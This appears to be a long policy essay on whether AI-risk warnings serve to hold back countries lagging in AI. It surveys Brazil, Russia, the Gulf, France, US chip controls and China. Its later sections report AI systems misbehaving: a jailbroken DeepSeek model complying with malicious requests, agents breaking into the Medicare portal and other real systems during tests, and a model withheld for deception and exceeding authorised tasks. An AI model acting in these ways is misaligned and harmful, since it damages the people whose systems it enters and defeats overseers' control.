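Brazil's complaint is mainly about concentration. Lula told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge", controlled by a few people and companies in even fewer countries. Araújo Castro had made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no treaty had created the inequality Lula described. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding one, had opened for signature only that month, and it does not limit who may develop the technology.

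That difference matters for the accusation because, if a few companies dominate by having the most money and chips, they will do so with or without safety rules. A rule that slowed them down might even help Brazil. Brazil's Senate seems to have seen no conflict between catching up and regulating. In December 2024 it passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI and place stricter duties on high-risk ones. The bill deals mostly with people's rights, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought about losing control of AI.

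When Brazil hosted the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders issued a separate statement on governing AI. They wanted the UN at the centre and wider access for developing countries. They also accepted that AI carried risks that governments should reduce. The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had rejected "technological monopolies" in a declaration in Havana in September 2023. Such statements have to satisfy governments with very different interests. Saudi Arabia, which could buy a large data centre, and Ethiopia, which would need help to pay for one, can both endorse wider access.

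Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. In November, Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called there for talks on a multilateral framework, and in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) he describes AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Barbados builds no frontier models and doesn't compete with anyone who does. It stands to gain from leading on AI safety, as it has led on climate finance, but its decision to host the summit is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the countries leading in AI want to talk about safety.

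Campaigners in the Global South sometimes go further than their governments. In July 2026, two coalitions used the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to call for an AI "paradigm" led by the Global South and based on human rights and environmental limits. Such limits would restrain both the American companies and the ministries that want more data centres.

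### Russia

Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that a monopoly on it would be undesirable. In November 2023, at an annual AI conference in Moscow, he called the dominance of foreign models in Russia dangerous and complained that some Western systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture.

Putin returned to the theme at the same conference in November 2026. In Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he warned against a situation in which someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working", or secretly uses the software for their own ends. He mentioned foreign partners who had left and put Russian businesses in difficulty. He added that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. In these remarks he worries that Russia will depend on systems its adversaries control, but he does not accuse the West of exaggerating AI risk.

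He also wants Russia to supervise the safety, quality and behaviour of its own models, according to RT's *Путин* (2026). Russian officials could use this goal to justify refusing international inspectors or making models repeat the government's opinions, so other countries need to know what Russia means by "safety" before they rely on its commitment to it.

Putin has nevertheless accepted that a treaty on AI is possible. In an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024, he said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder. But he expected countries to reach an international agreement once they felt threatened by uncontrolled development, as they had with nuclear weapons. He gave no date for such an agreement, so the statement did not commit him to any limits now.

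Putin's view of the AI race has changed. In 2026 he recalled his remark about ruling the world and said the situation was now radically different. Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* reports his view that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) adds his explanation that success depends on people and autonomous systems working together.

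Between the two remarks, Russia invaded Ukraine, lost legal access to the best chips and fell far behind. Putin plausibly came to believe the new view because it is more comfortable for a country in that position, much as Vaishnaw's is for India. But he may also have been responding to evidence, since strong open-weight models spread quickly after 2023 and a country could obtain good AI without leading the field. One test is whether he would still say leadership is not decisive if Russia regained it.

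### The Gulf

Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, has used history to argue against restricting AI early. At a business forum in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, he said that the Middle East had fallen behind because its rulers banned the printing press. He said calligraphers had feared for their jobs and religious scholars had feared false copies of the Quran, and he compared these worries with today's fears of unemployment and misinformation from AI.

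Historians dispute whether Ottoman sultans ever imposed such a ban. Even if they did, a printing press could not act against its owner, so the story is a better argument against overreacting to job losses than against taking precautions over loss of control. Al Olama blames his own region's caution for its decline, whereas List blamed a foreign power, so Al Olama has no need to accuse anyone of bad faith.

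The Emirates had joined the Bletchley declaration earlier that month. The two positions are compatible if Al Olama opposes broad restrictions but accepts narrow ones on the most dangerous systems. Holding both also suits a state that wants to become a major host of data centres. It needs licences from Washington to import American chips, so it can hardly accuse Washington of inventing the danger.

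### France

French officials have voiced some of the same suspicions, even though France is rich, a nuclear power and an American ally. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron criticised the European Union's new AI law, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France had just joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct.

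By then the French government had set up a commission on AI under the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot. It reported in March 2024 and made 25 recommendations. The members warned against too much pessimism or too much optimism, and proposed spending about €5 billion a year for five years so that France could compete. They also accepted oversight and recommended a world organisation for AI.

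The commission's members included Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta. LeCun had publicly accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to gain control of regulation by spreading fear. He was speaking for himself, so the accusation should not count as French policy. But Mistral and Meta both released open-weight models, which strict safety rules would have threatened. The commission was therefore likely to hear sincere arguments against alarm from members who also profited from them.

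When Macron hosted the 2025 summit in Paris, with Modi as co-chair, he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. According to Singh and colleagues, the final statement concentrated on sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and moved away from the existential threats discussed at the first two summits. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity. Britain declined to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little to address national security.

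France had created a national institute to evaluate AI safety less than two weeks before the summit. Like India, it pays for some research into AI's dangers while telling the public to concentrate on the opportunity. The French case makes it less likely that suspicion of AI warnings comes mainly from poverty or colonial memory. Being second or third in the race, with a national company to protect, may be enough to make a country suspicious.

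### Do safety rules enforce underdevelopment?

Academics have argued more strongly than most ministers that the proposed remedies for AI risk are unfair. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Gupta and Reddie, both of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that "security" in AI has come to mean restricting access to computing power. For the Global South, they write, this amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment", an idea they credit to Abdullah Safir and colleagues. They argue that rules based on how much computing a developer uses hinder local innovation and force poorer countries to rent AI from richer ones. They give no figures on how many developers in poorer countries such rules have stopped.

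One rule they criticise is President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required American developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

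or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million.

Few developers in lagging states have come near that figure. Falcon 180B, which an institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, was one of the largest open-weight models of its day. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 per cent of the threshold. A start-up in Nairobi or São Paulo would have been even further below it. Developers who crossed the threshold also faced only a duty to report, not a ban, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

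A national programme could cross the threshold, however. By early 2026 India had made 38,000 AI chips available through a government scheme. If all of them were H100s and worked on a single model, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days, though in practice the chips vary and many users share them. But chips keep improving, so a fixed threshold will apply to more countries every year. The leaders passed it when there were few rules to follow. A lagging state could reasonably ask regulators to review the threshold as the technology changes.

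Gupta and Reddie have a stronger case with the export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It gave close allies easy access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states. The basic cap was about 50,000 H100s per country over three years, although approved companies could buy more. India was aiming for 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, so the cap might well have slowed it down. Most African countries were far below the limit, so it would have made no difference to them. The Trump administration announced within four months that it would withdraw the rule.

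Their claim therefore holds for chip quotas and a few ambitious countries, but not for reporting thresholds in general. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, where they argue that Chinese companies trained excellent models on chips that export controls allowed, and that Ukraine's army uses very small models on modest hardware. If limited hardware is enough for that, it should be enough for many useful civilian purposes too. They could answer that China has engineers and money that Zambia lacks, but then Zambia is held back mainly by its shortage of engineers and money.

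Scholars from the Global South have also argued that their governments should worry more about AI risk. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) give six reasons. AI could destroy the advantage of cheap labour, make wars more damaging, entrench dictators, manipulate people on a new scale and further marginalise local cultures. It might also escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

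Five of those reasons apply even if loss of control never happens, so an official who thinks it is a Western fantasy would still have grounds to care how fast the most capable systems arrive. This weakens the wrong-priority claim, because if the same systems also threaten jobs, peace and political freedom, one policy could address several dangers. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues concede that poverty and conflict already take up most of these governments' attention, which is a good explanation for why so few have followed their advice.

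### What official speech can reveal

Official statements are better evidence of what these governments want than of what they believe. India wants reliable access to American models and a say in the rules. Kenya and South Africa want computing power and outside evaluation. Russia wants systems that nobody abroad can switch off, and France wants room for its AI company Mistral to grow. Each would want the same thing whether its leaders feared losing control of AI or thought that fear absurd.

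Officials rarely say that the danger is unreal, which could mean that they believe in it or that they see an advantage in not denying it. Denial might help a government resist restrictions, but it would also weaken any request for compensation, because the government would be asking for payment to guard against a danger it says doesn't exist. A minister who privately disbelieves the warnings may therefore do better to accept them politely and ask for chips. Commentators and company founders don't have to negotiate, which may be why they dismiss the warnings more freely.

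Specific requests are more useful than general speeches because another government can respond to them. Krishnan, for example, asked for protection against sudden cut-offs. Washington could respond by offering India guaranteed access to frontier models in return for inspections and a limit on the largest training runs. The terms India accepted and the terms it tried to remove would show far more about its fears than the New Delhi declaration does.

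## What the leading countries and companies have done

American officials have said that they want to stay ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States clearly wants to hold back some of the countries behind it, but it is harder to tell whether the warnings about AI are connected to that aim.

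### Chip controls since 2022

The department justified the October 2022 rule by pointing to China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Loss of control of AI was not among its main reasons, so the United States restricted its main rival without relying on fears of an AI catastrophe. The rule came before ChatGPT's release and nearly eight months before the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

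Companies looked for ways round the rule, and the department kept closing them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, and in October 2023 the department restricted most of those too. In November 2023 it began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says this requirement remains in force, although since May 2025 the department has not enforced parts of a rule that Biden's government issued in January 2025. That rule set chip quotas for most countries and put controls on the unpublished parameters of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

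In January 2026 the US government loosened its restrictions on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. It limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. A month earlier, Trump had said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

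A government whose only aim was to hold China back would not have let Nvidia sell H200 chips there. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. But few chips had arrived by July, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Slow licensing or Chinese reluctance to buy could explain the small number. The policy is also hard to reconcile with great fear of AI, since a government that expected Chinese laboratories to cause a catastrophe would hardly let them buy chips in return for a share of the revenue.

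The department tightened the rules again in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The new rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

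US export controls also affect countries that Washington does not regard as adversaries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that chips sold there carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

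The stated problem in these five countries is smuggling, not dangerous AI of their own, yet their companies bear the delays and paperwork. The rule covers Singapore even though it had already joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The claim that the remedy is unfair is strong here, and would remain so even if the rule worked perfectly, because the benefit goes mainly to the United States.

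### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

The best documentary evidence against the companies is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It urges Washington to tighten chip controls and to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. Anthropic writes that if the United States and its allies do both, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It puts the existing lead at several months or more.

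Anthropic plainly states the motive that its accusers suspect. But most of its argument is about AI that works as its owners intend. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models for surveillance, repression, hacking and weapons. Someone who didn't believe that AI could escape human control could make the same argument.

The second argument is about safety. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without careful testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. American government testers also tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model complied with 94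 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The testers worked for a government with a stake in the result, but DeepSeek had published the model's parameters, so researchers in Delhi or Nairobi could repeat the test.

A long lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of that time to be careful. A laboratory with an 18-month lead could spend a year testing a model and still release it first, or it could release the model immediately and stay further ahead. Rivals cannot verify which it plans to do, and investors will usually prefer the immediate release.

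Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. The Baruch Plan of 1946 gives some reason to doubt this. The United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy but meant to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. A country far behind may see an agreement as making its position permanent, and the country far ahead has less to gain from signing one.

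Anthropic has a strong interest in believing that an American lead is the safest outcome, so the belief may well be motivated. The way to test this would be to offer the company a verified limit on AI development that protected everyone but made it give up the lead. Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development was not such a test, because he wanted to keep the chip controls on China.

### The June order

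On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

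The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

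On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the order's controls altogether. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

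Sorting users by nationality looks like an attempt to keep other countries behind, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. But officials may have had a less sinister reason. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country, so officials who wanted to act within hours may have used the power they already had. Brian Egan, a former government lawyer, describes the order as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, which held back an American company's sales at home as well as abroad.

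Whatever the motive, foreigners learned that Washington could take away a service they relied on. ARY News' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) quotes Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, as saying the United States had "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Edward Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, sympathised with the safety concern but thought foreigners would still be wary, because the Trump administration so often uses tariffs and sanctions against its allies.

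### Selling American AI abroad

Washington responded to the complaints by promoting American AI. On 16 July the State Department sent its diplomats a cable with arguments against "AI sovereignty", the idea that a country should have AI under its own control. According to ARY News, the department told them to promote American products as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. It also assured them that "there is no government 'magic button'". The government had lifted the June order 16 days earlier.

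Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, had already publicly criticised a UN-backed vision in which every country would own a minimum of computers, data and models. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he called it "backward and counterproductive" and warned in the subtitle that it was the surest way to stay a generation behind.

This is the closest match in AI to the conduct List described. Britain told Germans to buy British goods and leave manufacturing to those who were good at it, and did not warn them that factories were dangerous. Helberg's advice may be right for many countries, since a small state that tried to build its own frontier model would probably waste its money. But Villèle's answer to Canning still applies, because a country that only buys may never learn to build, and the June order showed what can happen to buyers.

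This advice does not appeal to fear of AI. A diplomat trying to sell American models has every reason to avoid saying that they might escape human control. If the government were using alarm to hold other countries back, its cables would be alarming, but this one was reassuring. A lagging state can therefore believe that Washington wants to keep it dependent and still take the risk warnings seriously, because they come from other people.

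A draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August 2026 went further. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports that the letter was addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. It warned them that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter did not name China, but President Xi Jinping had launched a rival organisation in July. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that the United States wants, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the rival organisation.

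The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first. It is evidence of what some officials wanted, but not of an adopted policy. By 19 August the Chinese organisation had grown from 29 members to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese state media called the American demand a "futile geopolitical gamble" in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026).

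### Who has been raising the alarm

US President Donald Trump has spent 2026 denying the danger that his country is suspected of inventing. In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The following month his government told diplomats to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in speeches, emails and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Trump apparently believes that AI is powerful but doubts that it is dangerous, which would give him every reason to race to develop it.

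Trump's government does act on some AI risks. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release. Both that order and the action against Anthropic were about people using AI to break into computers. Neither shows that the government fears an AI acting on its own, so they don't contradict what Trump says about extinction.

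Independent scientists and people inside the companies have given the starker warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, works at a university in Montreal. More than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories have also warned of the risks. Many probably own shares in their employers, so a real slowdown would cost them money, although rules that kept out competitors might make them money.

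This weakens the accusation's second premise more than it supports the warnings, because scientists can be wrong and a laboratory's employees share its assumptions as well as its data. But anyone who argues that the United States uses fear to keep others behind has to explain why the American government is trying to calm fears about AI.

### Incidents that outsiders could check

Several AI systems attacked outside organisations in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

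Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

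As with the Hugging Face breach, the victims can check these reports against their own records. Australian investigators can examine the Medicare portal without trusting OpenAI. The three-month delay in disclosure also counts against the idea that companies exaggerate danger for gain, because a company that wanted to frighten its competitors would have publicised the breach at once. The delay is consistent with the company finding the breach embarrassing.

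Sceptics can reply, as Ahmadzai did about the Hugging Face breach, that people made the mistakes. Someone did connect Anthropic's tests to the internet, and better procedures would have prevented some of the incidents. But the warning has always included careless people, and it becomes more plausible if several of the richest companies in the field cannot reliably contain their test systems. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. They make it more believable that a model will ignore its limits, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people could stop a far more capable one.

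### What the leaders have given up

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its operators intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

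Holding back a finished model costs money and gives competitors time, so doing it is moderate evidence that a company's fear is sincere. Businesses would not want to buy an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions, so even a company with no fear of catastrophe might have shelved this one. If the probability of shelving it is 0.8 for a company that sincerely fears its models and 0.4 for one that cares only about its products, an observer who began with even odds that OpenAI's fear was sincere should raise that to 67 per cent. OpenAI lost only weeks of sales, because it released a successor in November.

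Anthropic says that it has also accepted disadvantages to its business for the sake of caution. Its June statement describes safeguards on Fable so broad that many users complained, and a rule that it must keep customers' data for 30 days to catch attempted misuse, which it says "carries real costs". Both measures guard mainly against hackers. They put a burden on the company whether or not a rival does the same, which makes them more convincing than a joint statement, but a large bank choosing a supplier might see them as selling points.

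The US government's measures are weaker evidence that it fears AI. It would want chip controls even if AI were harmless. The June order hurt Anthropic far more than it hurt the officials who issued it. Selling H200s gave up part of the American lead, a sacrifice of the kind that countries behind in AI say they want to see, but the government did it for money and asked for nothing on safety.

Countries behind in AI have so far seen leading companies delay individual products, but no leading company has stopped building more capable models while its rivals continued. This is only weak evidence that the companies' warnings are insincere, because a company that believes its own warnings may still keep building to avoid falling behind its competitors.

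### The same accusation inside the United States

Americans accuse their own companies of much the same thing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said he was afraid of where the technology was going. Sacks blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups.

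Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed a California safety law whose main duties do not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, because the law costs small rivals less than it costs Anthropic. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, a scheming company would seek rules that cost its rivals more than itself. Sacks could still argue that a modest law makes a harsher one more likely, or that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic win customers.

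Sacks has interests too, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in start-ups tend to dislike regulation. He complained about fear-mongering more than any other official, but he also wanted to loosen controls on other countries by selling American chips more widely. Chinese commentators can quote him as a White House insider, but he was accusing Anthropic of holding back Americans. Even if he was right, that wouldn't show that anyone was using safety warnings against China.

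A newer argument concerns the timing of the warnings. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the largest American AI companies are issuing them while cheap open-weight models from China are taking some of their business. If customers can download a model for free that is almost as good, a law restricting open release would be worth a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic.

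The warnings predate Chinese competition, however. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016. DeepSeek's R1, the first Chinese open-weight model to frighten American investors, appeared in January 2025. A sceptic could be right that Altman needed to sound important in 2015 because he was about to start a company, but that is a different argument from the one about Chinese competition.

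Warnings and Chinese market share may also have grown together because models improved. Better models do more damage when they go wrong, and cheap copies of them are good enough for more customers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare how the companies' warnings changed after a serious incident and after a strong Chinese release.

The content of a warning also helps show whether it is self-serving. A warning that AI may escape our control discourages customers from buying anyone's AI, including the speaker's. The claim that "Chinese AI is less safe than ours" is ordinary advertising for the speaker's products and deserves more skepticism, even when it is true. Most of the break-ins that the companies disclosed in 2026 involved their own models, and admitting to those did nothing to win customers from DeepSeek.

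The argument about timing is stronger against the remedies than against the warnings themselves. Anthropic's May paper treats distillation and open-weight release as safety problems, but both are also how cheaper competitors catch up. A regulator could accept that the danger is real and ask for rules based on what a model can do, whether its owner sells access to it or publishes its weights.

### Offers that could make the warnings credible

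Several proposals could make the leaders' warnings more believable, either by having the leaders pay for something the followers want or by letting the followers check the evidence.

| Offer | Who would pay | What a follower could verify | What has been delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund for computing power and skills | Governments, companies and foundations, voluntarily | The chips, money and training it receives | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
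| Benefit-sharing schemes | Leading states and their companies | What it receives, but not what the leader withholds | Published designs, none adopted as a safety bargain |
| UN scientific panel | The UN and donors | Published research, but not the companies' secrets | 40 members, appointed in February 2026 |
| Joint testing | The governments whose institutes take part | Results on models its own staff can run | Several exercises, mostly on open-weight models |
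| Verified mutual slowdown | Both sides, in lost progress | Chips and data centres, if inspectors can enter | Nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Incident reports and independent checks, if companies must cooperate | Britain's proposal of November 2026 |

At the New Delhi summit, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he said was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That sum would rent about 171,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. If donors gave the full amount and the UN divided it equally among the 118 countries that had joined none of the main AI governance initiatives, each would get about $25 million, enough to rent about 1,450 chips for a year.

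That amount would help universities and public services, but it is less than a fifth of the cost of a training run at Biden's old reporting threshold. Such a fund therefore poses little risk of spreading frontier AI, which makes Washington's hostility to it harder to justify on safety grounds. Recipients could easily tell whether the help had arrived. They might still need an American licence to buy the best chips, as Brazil now does however it pays for them.

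*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that leaders could share: resources such as chips, access to finished AI systems, and the money that AI earns. Access costs the leader least and is easiest to take back, as the June order showed. Money is harder to take back, and it doesn't help anyone build a dangerous model unless they spend it on one.

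The United States already shares some benefits of AI, but it asks for loyalty in return. According to AsiaOne, members of Pax Silica gain access to joint investments in AI projects, and the group aims to align their export controls. A country that joins learns that Washington values its minerals and its cooperation against China, but not whether Washington is afraid of AI, because the offer doesn't depend on how safely anyone builds it. Countries would learn far more about that if the United States offered the same investments to any country that accepted safety inspections, including members of China's organisation.

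The UN panel is meant to do for AI part of what the IPCC does for climate. The General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel cannot force companies to hand over test results, but it can still help countries that are behind in AI, because its members come from every region and none is there to sell an AI company's products. The American vote is hard to reconcile with a plan to spread fear through experts, because such a plan would have needed a panel like this one.

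Joint testing brings other countries closer to the evidence of risk. Government AI safety institutes from several countries, including Kenya and Singapore, have tested models together. In one exercise in early 2025, they checked safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found problems that tests in English would miss. But they used open-weight models, which any of them could have downloaded anyway. Anthropic's statement on its closed model Fable 5 describes thousands of hours of testing before launch, and the only foreign government body it names is British.

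A company could let institutes in Nairobi or New Delhi test such a model before release with little downside beyond some delay and a greater risk of leaks. Experts in follower countries could then check for the dangerous behaviour themselves. But the June order covered all foreign nationals, so foreign testers would have lost access just when the government thought the model was unsafe. An offer of testing access would therefore be credible only if the US government promised it as well as the company.

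A verified mutual slowdown would be the most convincing offer, but whom it helped would depend on its terms. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If both stop for a year, the lead is still eight months afterward. If both continue at half speed, the follower needs 16 months to reach the leader's current level, so an apparently equal slowdown doubles the lead in time. If both accept a ceiling at the leader's current level, the follower catches up in eight months. A follower is therefore right to ask which of these the leader means when it proposes a mutual slowdown.

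Verification would also have to be stricter for the leader. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It could then hide a tenth of its chips and still have more computing power in secret than China had in total. If China hid a tenth of its own chips, they would amount to less than 1 per cent of the American stock. As Anthropic's policy widened the American lead, China would need more intrusive inspections before it could trust an American promise to slow down. American laboratories have not opened their data centres to Chinese inspectors, and Trump has shown no interest in asking them to.

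In the most recent offer, on 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue it through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027.

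The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so countries behind in AI would help write the terms, as Wagner and Chandrasekhar had asked. Disclosure would have helped Australia, which waited three months to hear about Medicare. Britain has not yet said who would pay for the checks or carry them out, or whether a company could refuse. A country behind in AI could ask during the negotiations for its own experts to take part in the checks, and would learn something from which governments objected.

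## China from 2023 to 2026: words compared with conduct

China voices the suspicion more loudly than any other country. It also trains models only months behind American ones and regulates AI closely at home, so outsiders can compare what its officials and newspapers say with what its government and companies do.

### From the 2023 initiative to official lists of risks

On 17 October 2023, the United States tightened its chip controls. The next day, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. In the initiative, China argued that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. It also asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times. China's official position has therefore, from the start, accepted that the danger is real while claiming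 that the remedy is unfair.

Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, went to Bletchley Park, repeated the point about equal rights, and joined a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. Joining committed China to very little. But China did not call the danger an American invention, though the summit was an obvious place to do it.

Some of China's best-known computer scientists had already given warnings. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 on extinction from AI. In October Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, wrote a paper with Hinton, Bengio and others about extreme risks from advanced systems. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that no AI should cross,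 such as copying or improving itself without human approval. These scientists gain nothing obvious from an American lead, and several work for Chinese state institutions.

Chinese authorities then wrote the concern into official documents. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Two months later a national standards committee published a framework that listed many risks, including AI acquiring resources, copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. The committee's September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

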